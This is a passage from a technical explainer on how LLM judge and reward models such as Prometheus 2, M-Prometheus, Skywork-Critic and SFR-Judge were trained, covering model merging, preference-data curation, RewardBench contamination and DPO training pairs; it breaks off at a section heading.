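In the main result, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The test used 45 answers, each with its own rubric, and excluded mathematics and coding. If these were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus would run from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the test can't show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 is the better judge. Kim and colleagues later measured a correlation of only 0.449 between the same judge's scores and human scores on FLASK, which has 2,000 answers.

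Annotators also preferred Prometheus's critiques to GPT-4's in 58.6% of cases. They rejected GPT-4's critiques mostly for being vague and Prometheus's mostly for being too harsh. The developers suspect that training a model only to assess answers makes it look for faults.

The first Prometheus was trained only to rate single answers, but it can choose between two by scoring each separately. Since the scores often tie, the developers sampled new ones until one answer scored higher. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 answer pairs with human labels for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the 13-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for its base model and 88.7% for GPT-4.

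### From ratings to comparisons

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues turned the same answers into the Preference Collection. Five answers to an instruction can form ten pairs:

$$\binom{5}{2} = \frac{5 \times 4}{2} = 10, \qquad 20{,}000 \times 10 = 200{,}000$$

In each pair, the answer with the higher intended score counts as better, so one GPT-4 wrote to earn a 4 beats one it wrote to earn a 2. The developers balanced the order so that A and B each win 100,000 times. The judge's input includes the criterion but not the descriptions of the five score levels, which would help little in a comparison.

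The critiques are the only new text in the dataset. GPT-4-1106, a later version of GPT-4, wrote them from a prompt that identified the better answer and asked for an explanation. Each critique had to compare the answers directly, name the winner only at the end, and avoid mentioning the reference answer. The winner comes last because the trained judge has to write its critique before giving a verdict. But since GPT-4's prompt included the verdict, it may have selected points to support it.

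Five annotators checked 200 examples. They found that 99.5% of the critiques fitted their verdict and 98.5% fitted the criterion. In 88% of cases they preferred the new critique to the two older single-answer critiques joined together. These figures are weak evidence that the labels are correct, because a writer who knows the verdict can easily produce a critique that fits it.

Pairs with neighbouring scores are the most likely to be mislabelled, because the response GPT-4 wrote to score a 4 may turn out slightly better than the one it wrote to score a 5. A response written to score a 1 will rarely be better than one written to score a 5. Four of the ten pairs for each instruction have neighbouring scores, which makes 80,000 pairs in all.

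### Training two judges and merging them

The developers wanted one model that could both rate and compare responses. They trained two copies of the same base model for one pass each, one on the Feedback Collection and one on the Preference Collection, then combined the parameters. The more obvious method would have been joint training, which mixes the two datasets. The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct for the smaller Prometheus 2 and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for the larger, both from Mistral AI.

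The simplest way to combine them is linear merging, a weighted average of each parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

Here θ_d comes from the rating model, θ_p comes from the comparison model, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one parameter was 0.50 in the base model, and training moved it to 0.60 in the rating model and 0.46 in the comparison model. With α = 0.5, the merged value is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.53.

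DARE-Linear works on the changes from the base model, here +0.10 and −0.04. It sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. If it drops half of them, each survivor doubles. For the parameter above, the possible results with α = 0.5 are:

| Changes that survive | Merged value |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.56 |
| Rating only | 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 |
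| Comparison only | 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

The average is still 0.53. But the two changes now overlap in only a quarter of the parameters, so they cancel each other out less often. The method relies on many of the changes being redundant.

Kim and colleagues tried six merging methods on the smaller model. DARE-Linear had the best average correlation on rating tests, at 0.660, compared with 0.652 for plain linear merging. On comparisons, the two reached 78.4% and 78.1%. The model merged with task arithmetic reached only 0.582 on ratings and sometimes produced a number when asked to choose between A and B. This result is hard to interpret because the printed formula for task arithmetic simplifies to the one for linear merging, so the code must have used different settings.

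The settings for the larger model also include a scaling factor of 1.95. If the two models were weighted equally, this would add nearly all of each model's changes to the base model, instead of half.

### Does merging beat joint training?

The main experiment compared merging with the alternatives. The rating column gives the average correlation with GPT-4-1106's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK. The comparison column gives the average accuracy in matching human choices on HHH Alignment, MT-Bench and Auto-J Eval, the test set of the earlier Auto-J judge.

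| Base model | Training | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.417 | 64.1% |
| | Ratings only | 0.539 | 64.8% |
| | Comparisons only | – | 72.6% |
| | Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% |
| | Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | None | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| | Ratings only | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| | Comparisons only | – | 75.4% |
| | Joint | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| | Merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

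The merged judges have the highest average in every column. Joint training gave worse ratings than training on ratings alone, which suggests that the two tasks interfere with each other.

The smaller merged judge's average of 0.624 is probably a little too high. It includes a FLASK correlation of 0.659, but the paper's main results give that score to the larger judge and 0.617 to the smaller one. With 0.617, the average falls to 0.610 and the order doesn't change. The paper also lists the smaller judge's merging method as linear in one place and DARE-Linear in another. This discrepancy doesn't explain the result, because linear merging alone scored higher than joint training on both Vicuna Bench (0.642 versus 0.548) and MT-Bench (0.543 versus 0.450).

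For comparisons, the advantage of merging is clear only with the larger model. With the smaller one, merging scores 0.4 percentage points higher on average, and joint training scores higher on HHH Alignment (80.1% against 74.7%). The developers also chose the merging method using the same benchmarks, which slightly favours the merged judges.

The benefit of merging a rating model with a comparison model seems to come from combining the two tasks. Averaging models can also improve accuracy by smoothing out their individual errors, so Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by merging two rating models that differed only in their random seed. The merged model's average correlation was 0.517, lower than the 0.539 of a single model. Two merged comparison models also did slightly worse than one.

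Ratings were most accurate when the two models were mixed at α = 0.5, and comparisons were most accurate at α = 0.3, which gives the comparison model more weight. The developers conclude that learning to compare improves a judge's ratings more than learning to rate improves its comparisons.

Their best current interpretation is that the two tasks are similar enough for merging to preserve both skills, but different enough for joint training to cause interference. This fits the results, but they proposed it afterwards and based it on a single pair of tasks, so it doesn't predict which other tasks would merge well.

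### Results for Prometheus 2

The next table compares the two judges with their untrained base models and GPT-4-1106. The FLASK column gives the correlation with human scores, and the other columns give accuracy on pairs without ties.

| Judge | FLASK | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval | Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.377 | 67.4% | 63.8% | 60.9% | 79.4% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% | 93.3% |
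| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.420 | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% | 84.0% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.679 | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 85.5% |

Training helped the weaker base model more consistently than the larger one. The larger judge gained 8 percentage points on HHH Alignment but less than 1 on MT-Bench. Both judges beat GPT-4 only on Preference Bench, whose labels rely on the same assumption about intended scores as the training data.

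Kim and colleagues say that the larger judge halved the gap between open judges and GPT-4 on FLASK. They measured the gap from the first Prometheus, which scored 0.449. Another open judge, Auto-J, scored 0.473 in their own results, and measured from that score, the gap shrank by about 40%. This was still a large improvement for open judges in 2024.

The judges also came to depend on reference answers. Without one, the smaller judge's correlation with human scores on FLASK fell from 0.545 to 0.425. The drop was smaller for GPT-4, from 0.679 to 0.616, and for Mistral-7B without judge training, from 0.374 to 0.331. Every example in the Feedback Collection includes a reference answer, so the judge was never trained without one. This makes the judges less useful to people who have no reference answer to supply.

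### M-Prometheus and the change of teacher

Pombal and colleagues extended the Prometheus models to other languages in 2025. They kept the English data written by GPT-4 and added examples in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, with 10,000 ratings and 10,000 comparisons in each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new examples, because in early trials its text in these languages was more fluent than GPT-4's. The critiques remained in English.

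The method is otherwise similar. Claude wrote an answer for each score, and the answer with the higher intended score won each comparison. But Pombal and colleagues used only five of the ten possible pairs. They compared the answer meant to earn a 5 with each of the others, and the 4 with the 2. Only one of these pairs has neighbouring scores, so the proportion of doubtful labels is probably lower. Half the new ratings also have no reference answer, which addresses the dependence on references.

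The training data also included 80,000 ratings of translations in eight language pairs. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training still used SFT.

The results were strongest on multilingual tests. On MM-Eval, which covers up to 18 languages, the largest judge was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 71.9% for GPT-4o and 68.2% for its base model. The 7-billion-parameter judge's rankings of literary translations had a rank correlation of 0.435 with human rankings, up from 0.177 before training. On the English RewardBench, however, training lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model from 82.4% to 79.7%.

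Much of a judge's skill comes from its base model, as Pombal and colleagues showed by training four base models on the Prometheus 2 data. The judge based on Mistral-7B reached 70.8% on RewardBench, while the one based on Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.7%. Qwen2.5-7B had already scored 78.2% without judge training, so training on GPT-4's feedback did not improve its RewardBench score, although it raised the rank correlation on literary translation from 0.177 to 0.284. Much of the improvement from Prometheus 2 to M-Prometheus on general English tests probably comes from the newer base model.

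The same experiment happens to provide a second comparison of merging and joint training. For simplicity, Pombal and colleagues trained these four judges jointly. Their Mistral judge therefore had the same base model and data as the smaller Prometheus 2, which they also tested. The merged judge won on all three general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Joint training | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 70.8% | 72.1% |
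| M-RewardBench (RewardBench in 23 other languages) | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| MM-Eval | 54.3% | 60.9% |

This supports the original finding, although two teams trained the judges separately and other details may have differed.

The effect of changing the teacher is harder to assess. Pombal and colleagues found that new examples written directly in three other languages worked better than translations on most tests, with 64.8% against 62.8% on MM-Eval. But Claude wrote the new examples, while the translations came from GPT-4's original data, so either the teacher or the method could account for the difference.

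### The line in 2026

Researchers still used the 2024 and 2025 models as baselines in 2026. *BoRP* (2026) presents a faster evaluation method and compares it with the 14-billion-parameter M-Prometheus, because that judge supports Chinese and shares a base model with one of the new evaluators. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges, including Prometheus 2, on the steps an AI agent plans when it uses software tools. Prometheus 2 scores one criterion at a time, so it needs four runs to produce the four scores that other judges give in one.

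*RubriX* (2026), which is not part of the Prometheus line, trains a rubric judge that writes no critique. It uses an ordinal objective, which takes the order of the score levels into account. SFT ignores this order. If the correct score is 5, the SFT loss on the score depends only on the probability of "5", so the penalty is the same whether the judge puts the remaining probability on 4 or on 1.

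## How Skywork-Critic was trained on a small curated preference set

Skywork-Critic learned mainly from labelled answer pairs, unlike Prometheus, which learned from long critiques by GPT-4. Skywork AI, part of the technology company Kunlun, released Skywork-Critic in September 2024 in two sizes, built on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-Instruct.

The main documentation for Skywork-Critic is a short model card, Skywork AI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models* (2024). It describes the training method only as instruction tuning, a form of SFT, and omits the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. It also includes no ablations and hardly any example counts, so outsiders can't tell which data made the judge accurate. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives much more detail about one of the data sources, a set of about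 80,000 answer pairs, but describes using it to train scalar reward models.

### Four kinds of training data

Skywork AI lists four sources:

- Cleaned open data. This means selected pairs from the public datasets behind the 80,000-pair set, plus open collections of critiques such as Open-Critic-GPT.
- In-house human annotations. Annotators compared pairs of answers and also scored single answers on many dimensions, with a reason for each score. There are only a few hundred of these, all in Chinese, because manual labels are expensive.
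- Synthetic critic data, in which a model deliberately produces a worse answer to pair with a good one.
- Chat data related to criticism, which helps the judge keep its ability to hold a conversation.

Skywork AI built the judge to compare pairs of answers. The company also shows the 70-billion-parameter version rating single answers, but warns that the model may do this poorly. In the example, Jane has 9 apples to share equally with her two siblings. One answer divides the apples between two people and concludes that each gets 4. The judge points out the mistake in its critique but still rates the answer 4 out of 5.

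### Making a worse answer on purpose

Skywork AI generated the synthetic data with two methods, using an approach similar to Self-taught Evaluator's. The invented examples below both start from the instruction "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" and the good answer "Six minutes, then cool it in cold water."

| Method | What the model does | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a similar instruction | Answers "How long should I boil an egg for a hard yolk?" | "Eleven minutes, then cool it in cold water." |
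| Insert a subtle error | Changes one detail of the good answer | "Six minutes, then leave it in the hot water until you want to eat." |

The answer about hard yolks is correct for a different question, so the judge has to check it against the instruction. The other answer is on topic and nearly right, but the judge has to account for the fact that the egg would keep cooking.

Both methods provide the label without separate annotation, because the developer knows which answer is meant to be worse. Prometheus relies on intended scores in a similar way, but the assumption is safer here because only the order of two answers has to be right. It can still fail if the similar instruction is so close to the original that its answer fits both, or if the "good" answer was already wrong. Skywork AI doesn't identify the model that wrote the worse answers or report any check of them.

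### A bare verdict

In its pairwise prompt, Skywork AI instructs the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, and output only the letter A or B in double square brackets. The judge therefore can't declare a tie or explain its choice. One suggested use is sorting answers into preferred and rejected ones for training chatbots with DPO, where nobody would read a critique.

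Skywork AI tested the judges on RewardBench. These are its accuracy figures, in per cent, next to those for SFR-Judge and the larger base model. In Chat Hard pairs, the worse answer looks better than it is.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 96.6 | 87.9 | 93.1 | 95.5 | 93.3 |
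| SFR-Judge 70B | 96.9 | 84.8 | 91.6 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 93.6 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 95.5 | 77.7 | 86.2 | 95.1 | 88.7 |

Training raised the larger model's accuracy by 18 percentage points on Chat Hard and by about 10 on safety and reasoning, but did not raise it on ordinary chat. The open data includes one dataset of misleading answers and another of safety prompts, which probably explains part of this pattern. SFR-Judge did better than Skywork-Critic on reasoning at both sizes. Its critiques may be the reason, since writing one lets a judge work through a problem before giving a verdict, but the two families were also trained on different data.

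### What the 80,000 pairs contain

Liu and colleagues began with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets and cut them to 81,973.

| Dataset | Pairs | Share | Source of the answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People and six models | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | Eight models | People |
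| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | 34% | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | 36% | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | 2% | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Air | 42 | 0.1% | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |

ArmoRM, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, supplied 73% of the labels, and people supplied 17%. A judge trained on this set therefore learns mostly to reproduce another model's preferences. Prometheus did too, but its training data also included the other model's reasons.

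The Magpie datasets are entirely synthetic. A chat model received only the opening of a user's turn and continued it with a plausible question. The model then wrote five answers to each question, and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

### Choosing the Magpie pairs

Magpie made up about 93% of the original pool, and Liu and colleagues worried that it would drown out the other datasets. They ranked its pairs by the average of the two ArmoRM scores, minus a correction, c:

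$$s = \frac{r_{\text{preferred}} + r_{\text{rejected}}}{2} - c$$

The correction is 0.1 for Air, 0.05 for Pro (Llama 3), and 0 for the other two. Liu and colleagues introduced it because ArmoRM often scored the small model behind Air higher than the 70-billion-parameter models, which they attributed to a bias in ArmoRM. They chose the corrections by hand, without searching for the best values, so that the typical scores followed the order they expected from the models' strength.

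Suppose an Air pair has scores of 0.17 and 0.13, and a Pro (Llama 3.1) pair has scores of 0.14 and 0.10. The Air pair has the higher average, 0.15 against 0.12, but the correction lowers it to 0.05, so the Air pair ranks below the Pro pair. Only 42 of the roughly 98,000 pairs in the published Air dataset were kept.

Liu and colleagues then kept the top 30% of the maths pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs, and the top 10% of everything else combined. As a result, half of the selected Magpie pairs are about maths, 14% are about code, and 1.3% are about creative writing.

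Ranking by the average score favours pairs in which both answers are good, and it ignores the gap between them. A pair with scores of 0.16 and 0.14 ranks the same as a pair with 0.20 and 0.10, although ArmoRM is more likely to have mislabelled the pair with the closer scores. Liu and colleagues wanted a range of gaps and don't claim that their rule is the best possible.

### Filtering the safety pairs

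WildGuardMix contains harmful and harmless prompts, with answers that either refuse or comply. Liu and colleagues paired the answers, preferring refusals for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones. They then filtered the pairs in two stages.

1. They tested an early reward model, trained on the other datasets. It already chose correctly on most of the ordinary pairs, so they dropped those and kept the adversarial ones, whose prompts disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful.
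2. They trained on all the adversarial pairs and found that the model lost more general accuracy than it gained in safety. They therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that the previous reward model had judged correctly.

The final selection improved safety scores with almost no loss elsewhere. The second filter probably removes many mislabelled pairs, but it also removes the attacks that the earlier model misjudged, which are the ones a safety judge most needs to learn.

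### Did the curation help?

Liu and colleagues trained reward models from two base models on three datasets. Preference 700K is an older mixture of eight public datasets. The table shows the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Unfiltered pool, 378K pairs | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Selected set, 80K pairs | 92.5% | 93.8% |

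They conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but most of the improvement came from the choice of datasets. The unfiltered pool already beat Preference 700K by 4.9 and 4.5 percentage points, and filtering added another 0.7 and 1.2 points. Filtering also shortened training, because two passes over the selected set take about a fifth as many steps as two passes over the pool.

Changing the loss helped less than changing the data. The reward models used the Bradley–Terry loss. For a prompt q with a better answer a⁺ and a worse answer a⁻, this is

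$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q, a^+) - r(q, a^-)\big)$$

Liu and colleagues tried seven alternatives on the larger model, and none beat its average of 93.8%. The closest reached 93.7%.

All these models were scalar reward models, so the results are only indirect evidence about Skywork-Critic. The SFT loss on a bare verdict has the same form as the reward model loss, with the log-odds of the correct letter in place of the difference between the two rewards, so a verdict-only judge may well learn the same thing from a useful pair as a reward model does. However, the judge reads both answers together and has to learn to ignore their order, and its training mixture also contained critiques and chat.

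The selected set's advantage is also less clear on other benchmarks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a scalar reward model on several datasets. Trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork set, the model scored 73.6% on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to misleading style, and 64.9% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to hard questions. Trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which has only about 9,000 human-labelled pairs, it scored 77.3% and 68.6%. The researchers work at NVIDIA, which makes the HelpSteer datasets, so the comparison is not neutral. Still, it suggests that the Skywork selection suited RewardBench particularly well.

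After releasing the models, Liu and colleagues cut the set to 66,000 pairs using manual inspection and several language models, which raised the RewardBench scores to 94.9% and 96.3%. Adding back 20,000 of the discarded Magpie pairs raised the scores to 95.5% and 96.8%. They didn't release these models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher scores meant better judgement or overfitting to the benchmark.

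### A shortcut in the Magpie Ultra pairs

*RM-R1* (2025), which presents reward models that generate reasoning before giving a judgement, reports a serious flaw in the set. In every pair from Magpie Ultra, only the rejected answer contains a formatting marker that opens a turn in a chat transcript. The rejected answers also tend to run over several turns. These pairs make up about 30% of the data and mainly cover maths and code.

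A model can therefore get these pairs right by looking for the marker, without checking any maths. This shortcut would work for a pairwise judge as well as for a reward model, but it would be useless on ordinary answers, which don't contain the marker. *RM-R1* left out all the Magpie Ultra pairs for this reason.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide indirect support in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained a separate reward model on each of 39 open datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks. The model trained on Magpie Ultra averaged 55.5%, the second-lowest result, compared with 67.0% for Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1). The largest Llama model wrote the Ultra answers, so by preferring data from stronger models, the team had included some of the weakest training data.

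The same test casts doubt on the hand-set corrections. The reward model trained on Air averaged 66.8%, slightly higher than the 66.2% for the one trained on Pro (Llama 3), so there was apparently little reason to exclude nearly all the Air pairs.

### Overlap with RewardBench

Skywork AI states in the model card that it checked thoroughly and that its training data contained no test information from RewardBench. This was wrong, at least for the prompts. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert searched for sequences of 7 to 13 words that appeared in prompts from both RewardBench and version 0.1 of the Skywork set. He found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, out of 2,985 test items, and 530 of the matched prompts were in the coding and maths sections. One of the clearest matches is a request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's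 personality.

Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra. Lambert, a maintainer of RewardBench, suspects that Meta trained Llama on some of these prompts. The model may have reproduced them when the Magpie method had it generate user questions. If so, developers can contaminate a dataset without copying from a benchmark.

Liu and colleagues responded by removing the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which left about 77,000 pairs in version 0.2. They counted matches with Lambert's script:

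| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork set, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork set, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |

The number of matching training prompts fell by 92%, but two thirds of the affected RewardBench prompts still had a match in another part of the data. Some of these matches are probably harmless, because seven words in a row can be a stock phrase. The script compared only prompts, so it did not check whether the training data contained RewardBench's answers.

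The reward models improved from 92.5% to 93.1% and from 93.8% to 94.3% when retrained without the overlap, whereas their scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. Removing all the remaining matches made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. Deleting those pairs also weakened the shortcut created by the marker in the Magpie Ultra answers, which could also explain the improvement. Unlike the original training, the retraining used a validation set to decide when to stop, which may have helped on its own.

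Skywork AI trained the critic before version 0.2 existed, and the critic's card gives no scores for a retrained judge, so the effect of the overlap on Skywork-Critic is unknown, although the reward models show no sign of a large one. A judge could also score well on RewardBench's maths questions by recognising the format. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that the preferred answers put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading.

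### Curation at a larger scale

For Skywork-Reward-V2, released in July 2025, the team started from version 0.2 of the 80,000-pair set and curated a collection 500 times larger. They gathered 40 million answer pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

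1. Language models tag each pair with its topic, how objective and controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs.
2. Human annotators check some of the pairs. They can use search engines and language models, but must make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-labelled ones. It then searches for new pairs that resemble those the model found difficult.
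4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The number of new pairs retrieved in step 3, k, depends on p, the probability the reward model gives to the human label:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A wrong choice adds eight similar pairs, while a correct one made with 75% confidence adds two.

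The second stage was automatic. The team kept a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified data, and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

Liu and colleagues tested the value of curation on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. In a separate test of one round, curation by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3.

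Human labels helped most when annotators had tags, tools and full guidelines. In another test, the starting model scored 71.0%. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4%, which may be noise. Labels made with the tags raised it to 72.1%, and labels made with the tags, tools and full guidelines raised it to 74.2%. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

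The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, while an earlier model with the same base, trained on version 0.2 of the small set, averaged 69.1%. More pairs helped once the team had a reliable way to check them, so the 2024 result, in which training on 80,000 pairs worked better than training on 378,000, doesn't mean that small sets are inherently better.

Zhilin Wang (2025) questioned these scores in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Wang, who also led the *HelpSteer3-Preference* work, noted that Skywork AI had not released the data, so outsiders couldn't check it for overlap with the benchmarks. He tested for overfitting with 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench. The prompts include an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. He removed this instruction and the repeated letters, then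 measured accuracy again.

| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B base | Original | Without the repeated letters |
|---|---|---|
| Small set, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| V2, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| V2, experimental 40M version | 80.5% | 66.9% |

The experimental version added pairs from the discarded pool to its training data, with their labels reversed. Its extra accuracy disappeared in Wang's test, which suggests it had partly learned the benchmark's format. The standard V2 model lost no more accuracy than the older one and stayed 16 percentage points ahead, so its advantage on these questions doesn't depend on the repeated letters.

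Wang also objected that the paper did not test whether the reward models help to train a chatbot. A later version tests this with Llama-3.1-8B on four chatbot benchmarks. After SFT, the chatbot averaged 33.2. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 40.9 with the 8-billion-parameter V2 reward model, but lowered it to 31.6 with the reward model of the same size trained on the small set.

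## How SFR-Judge was trained on correct and incorrect judgements

Like Prometheus, SFR-Judge writes critiques, but most of the correct verdicts used to train it come from datasets that people had already labelled. Wang and colleagues at Salesforce posted a preprint in September 2024 and published the final version at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. They wanted one judge that could do all three assessment tasks and follow any criteria a user supplies. They argued that judges trained on fewer than 100,000 pairwise examples with fixed criteria carry over poorly to other settings, such as long answers or comparisons that allow a tie.

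Wang and colleagues first paired correct judgements with incorrect ones, following the usual pipeline for judges that write critiques. From these pairs they made two more kinds of training pair, one with only verdicts and one in which the model reconstructs the original answers. They trained on all three kinds together, using SFT+DPO.

### The labelled data

Wang and colleagues list 17 datasets with human labels and five synthetic ones. Four of the 22 serve two tasks, so they appear twice in this table.

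| Task | Human labels | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Chatbot Arena, Fine-Grained RLHF, HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness sets), BeaverTails (helpfulness and harmlessness sets), PRM800K, CHAMP, CommitPack | Prometheus, OffsetBias, UltraFeedback, CodeUltraFeedback, COFFEE |
| Single rating | HelpSteer, HelpSteer2, HH-RLHF red teaming, WikiBio Hallucination | Prometheus, UltraFeedback, CodeUltraFeedback |
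| Yes/no classification | Fine-Grained RLHF, RAGTruth, BeaverTails QA, HaluEval, SEAHORSE | None |

Besides chat, the mixture includes mathematics from PRM800K and CHAMP, code from CommitPack and COFFEE, and labels from RAGTruth for whether an answer is faithful to documents supplied with the question. Wang and colleagues based their choice of human-labelled datasets on that of FLAMe, an earlier judge that another team trained with SFT, but concentrated on answers by models from 2023 or later. They added the synthetic datasets to teach particular skills, such as scoring against a detailed rubric.

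The SFR-Judge team wrote the rubrics by hand. When the instructions given to a dataset's original annotators were available, the team kept them in the rubric, so the judge reads much the same criteria as the people who chose the labels. Otherwise, the team wrote new criteria to fit the task.

### Sampling judgements from the teacher

In an invented example of pairwise comparison, the judge must choose the answer that follows the instruction more accurately. The user asks, "My train leaves at 14:10 and the station is 25 minutes' walk away. When should I set off to be ten minutes early?" Answer A is "Set off at 13:35." Answer B is "Set off at 13:45. That leaves you the full 25 minutes for the walk." The label is A, because someone who follows answer B arrives just as the train leaves.

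The teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gets the criterion, the question and both answers, but not the label. It writes 20 judgements at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves enough randomness for them to differ. Suppose 14 end with A, the correct verdict, and six with B.

In Prometheus 2, GPT-4 was given the winner before it wrote the critique. SFR-Judge's teacher, Llama, has to choose the winner itself, so when its verdict is correct, the critique is more likely to contain the reasons that led to it. If Llama can't tell which answer is better and guesses, about ten of its 20 judgements will still match the label by luck, and their critiques will be no sounder than the other ten. Such an input provides many pairs of correct and incorrect judgements, but training on them with DPO can teach the judge little about good reasoning.

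Single ratings have five possible verdicts, and only an exact match with the label counts as correct. If the label is 5, judgements that end in 4 and in 1 are both incorrect. DPO may therefore lower the probability of a sensible critique that missed the label by one point.

### Three kinds of training pair

The table shows what the train example contributes to each kind of pair.

| Kind of pair | Input | Preferred output | Rejected output |
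|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and verdict | Criterion, question, both answers | "A gets you there at 14:00, ten minutes early. B gets you there at 14:10, as the train leaves. Result: A" | "Both allow for the walk, but B also explains its timing. Result: B" |
| Verdict only | The same, with a request for the verdict alone | "Result: A" | "Result: B" |
| Response deduction | Criterion, question, and the correct judgement from the first row | The original answers A and B | "A: Leave at 13:35 and you'll arrive at 14:00. B: Leave at 13:45 and you'll arrive at 14:10." |

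The first kind trains the judge to reason. The preferred critique calculates both arrival times, while the rejected one praises an explanation without checking it.

The verdict-only pairs address a problem with the first kind of pair, where the verdict is one token among hundreds. Wang and colleagues make them by deleting the critiques from pairs of the first kind and changing the instructions to ask only for a verdict, which requires no new samples. In their ablation, these pairs noticeably raised pairwise accuracy, even though the judge still wrote critiques at test time.

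In response deduction, the model gets a correct judgement and has to write the answers it describes, which reverses the judge's usual job. Wang and colleagues reason that a model can do this only if it understands what kind of answer earns a given judgement. In the example, it has to work out that someone who arrives at 14:10 after a 25-minute walk must have left at 13:45.

This is also the only part of the training in which the model outputs the assessed answers instead of receiving them as input. The preferred output includes answer B, which is wrong, so the model learns to write a bad answer when the judgement describes one. This suits the task, which is to recover what the other model wrote.

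The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generates the rejected reconstructions. Wang and colleagues consider a weaker model good enough for this because a critique never preserves everything in the original answers, so any model's reconstruction will be worse than the original. "Worse" here only means less faithful. For example, the rejected output in the table has both departure times right and differs only in wording.

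The original answers in these pairs come from many different models and people, while every rejected answer comes from Llama 8B. A model could therefore lower its loss by learning to avoid Llama's style, without using the judgement. The developers didn't test for this. In their ablation, response deduction helps slightly on pairwise comparison and classification, and hurts slightly on single rating.

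### When all 20 judgements agree

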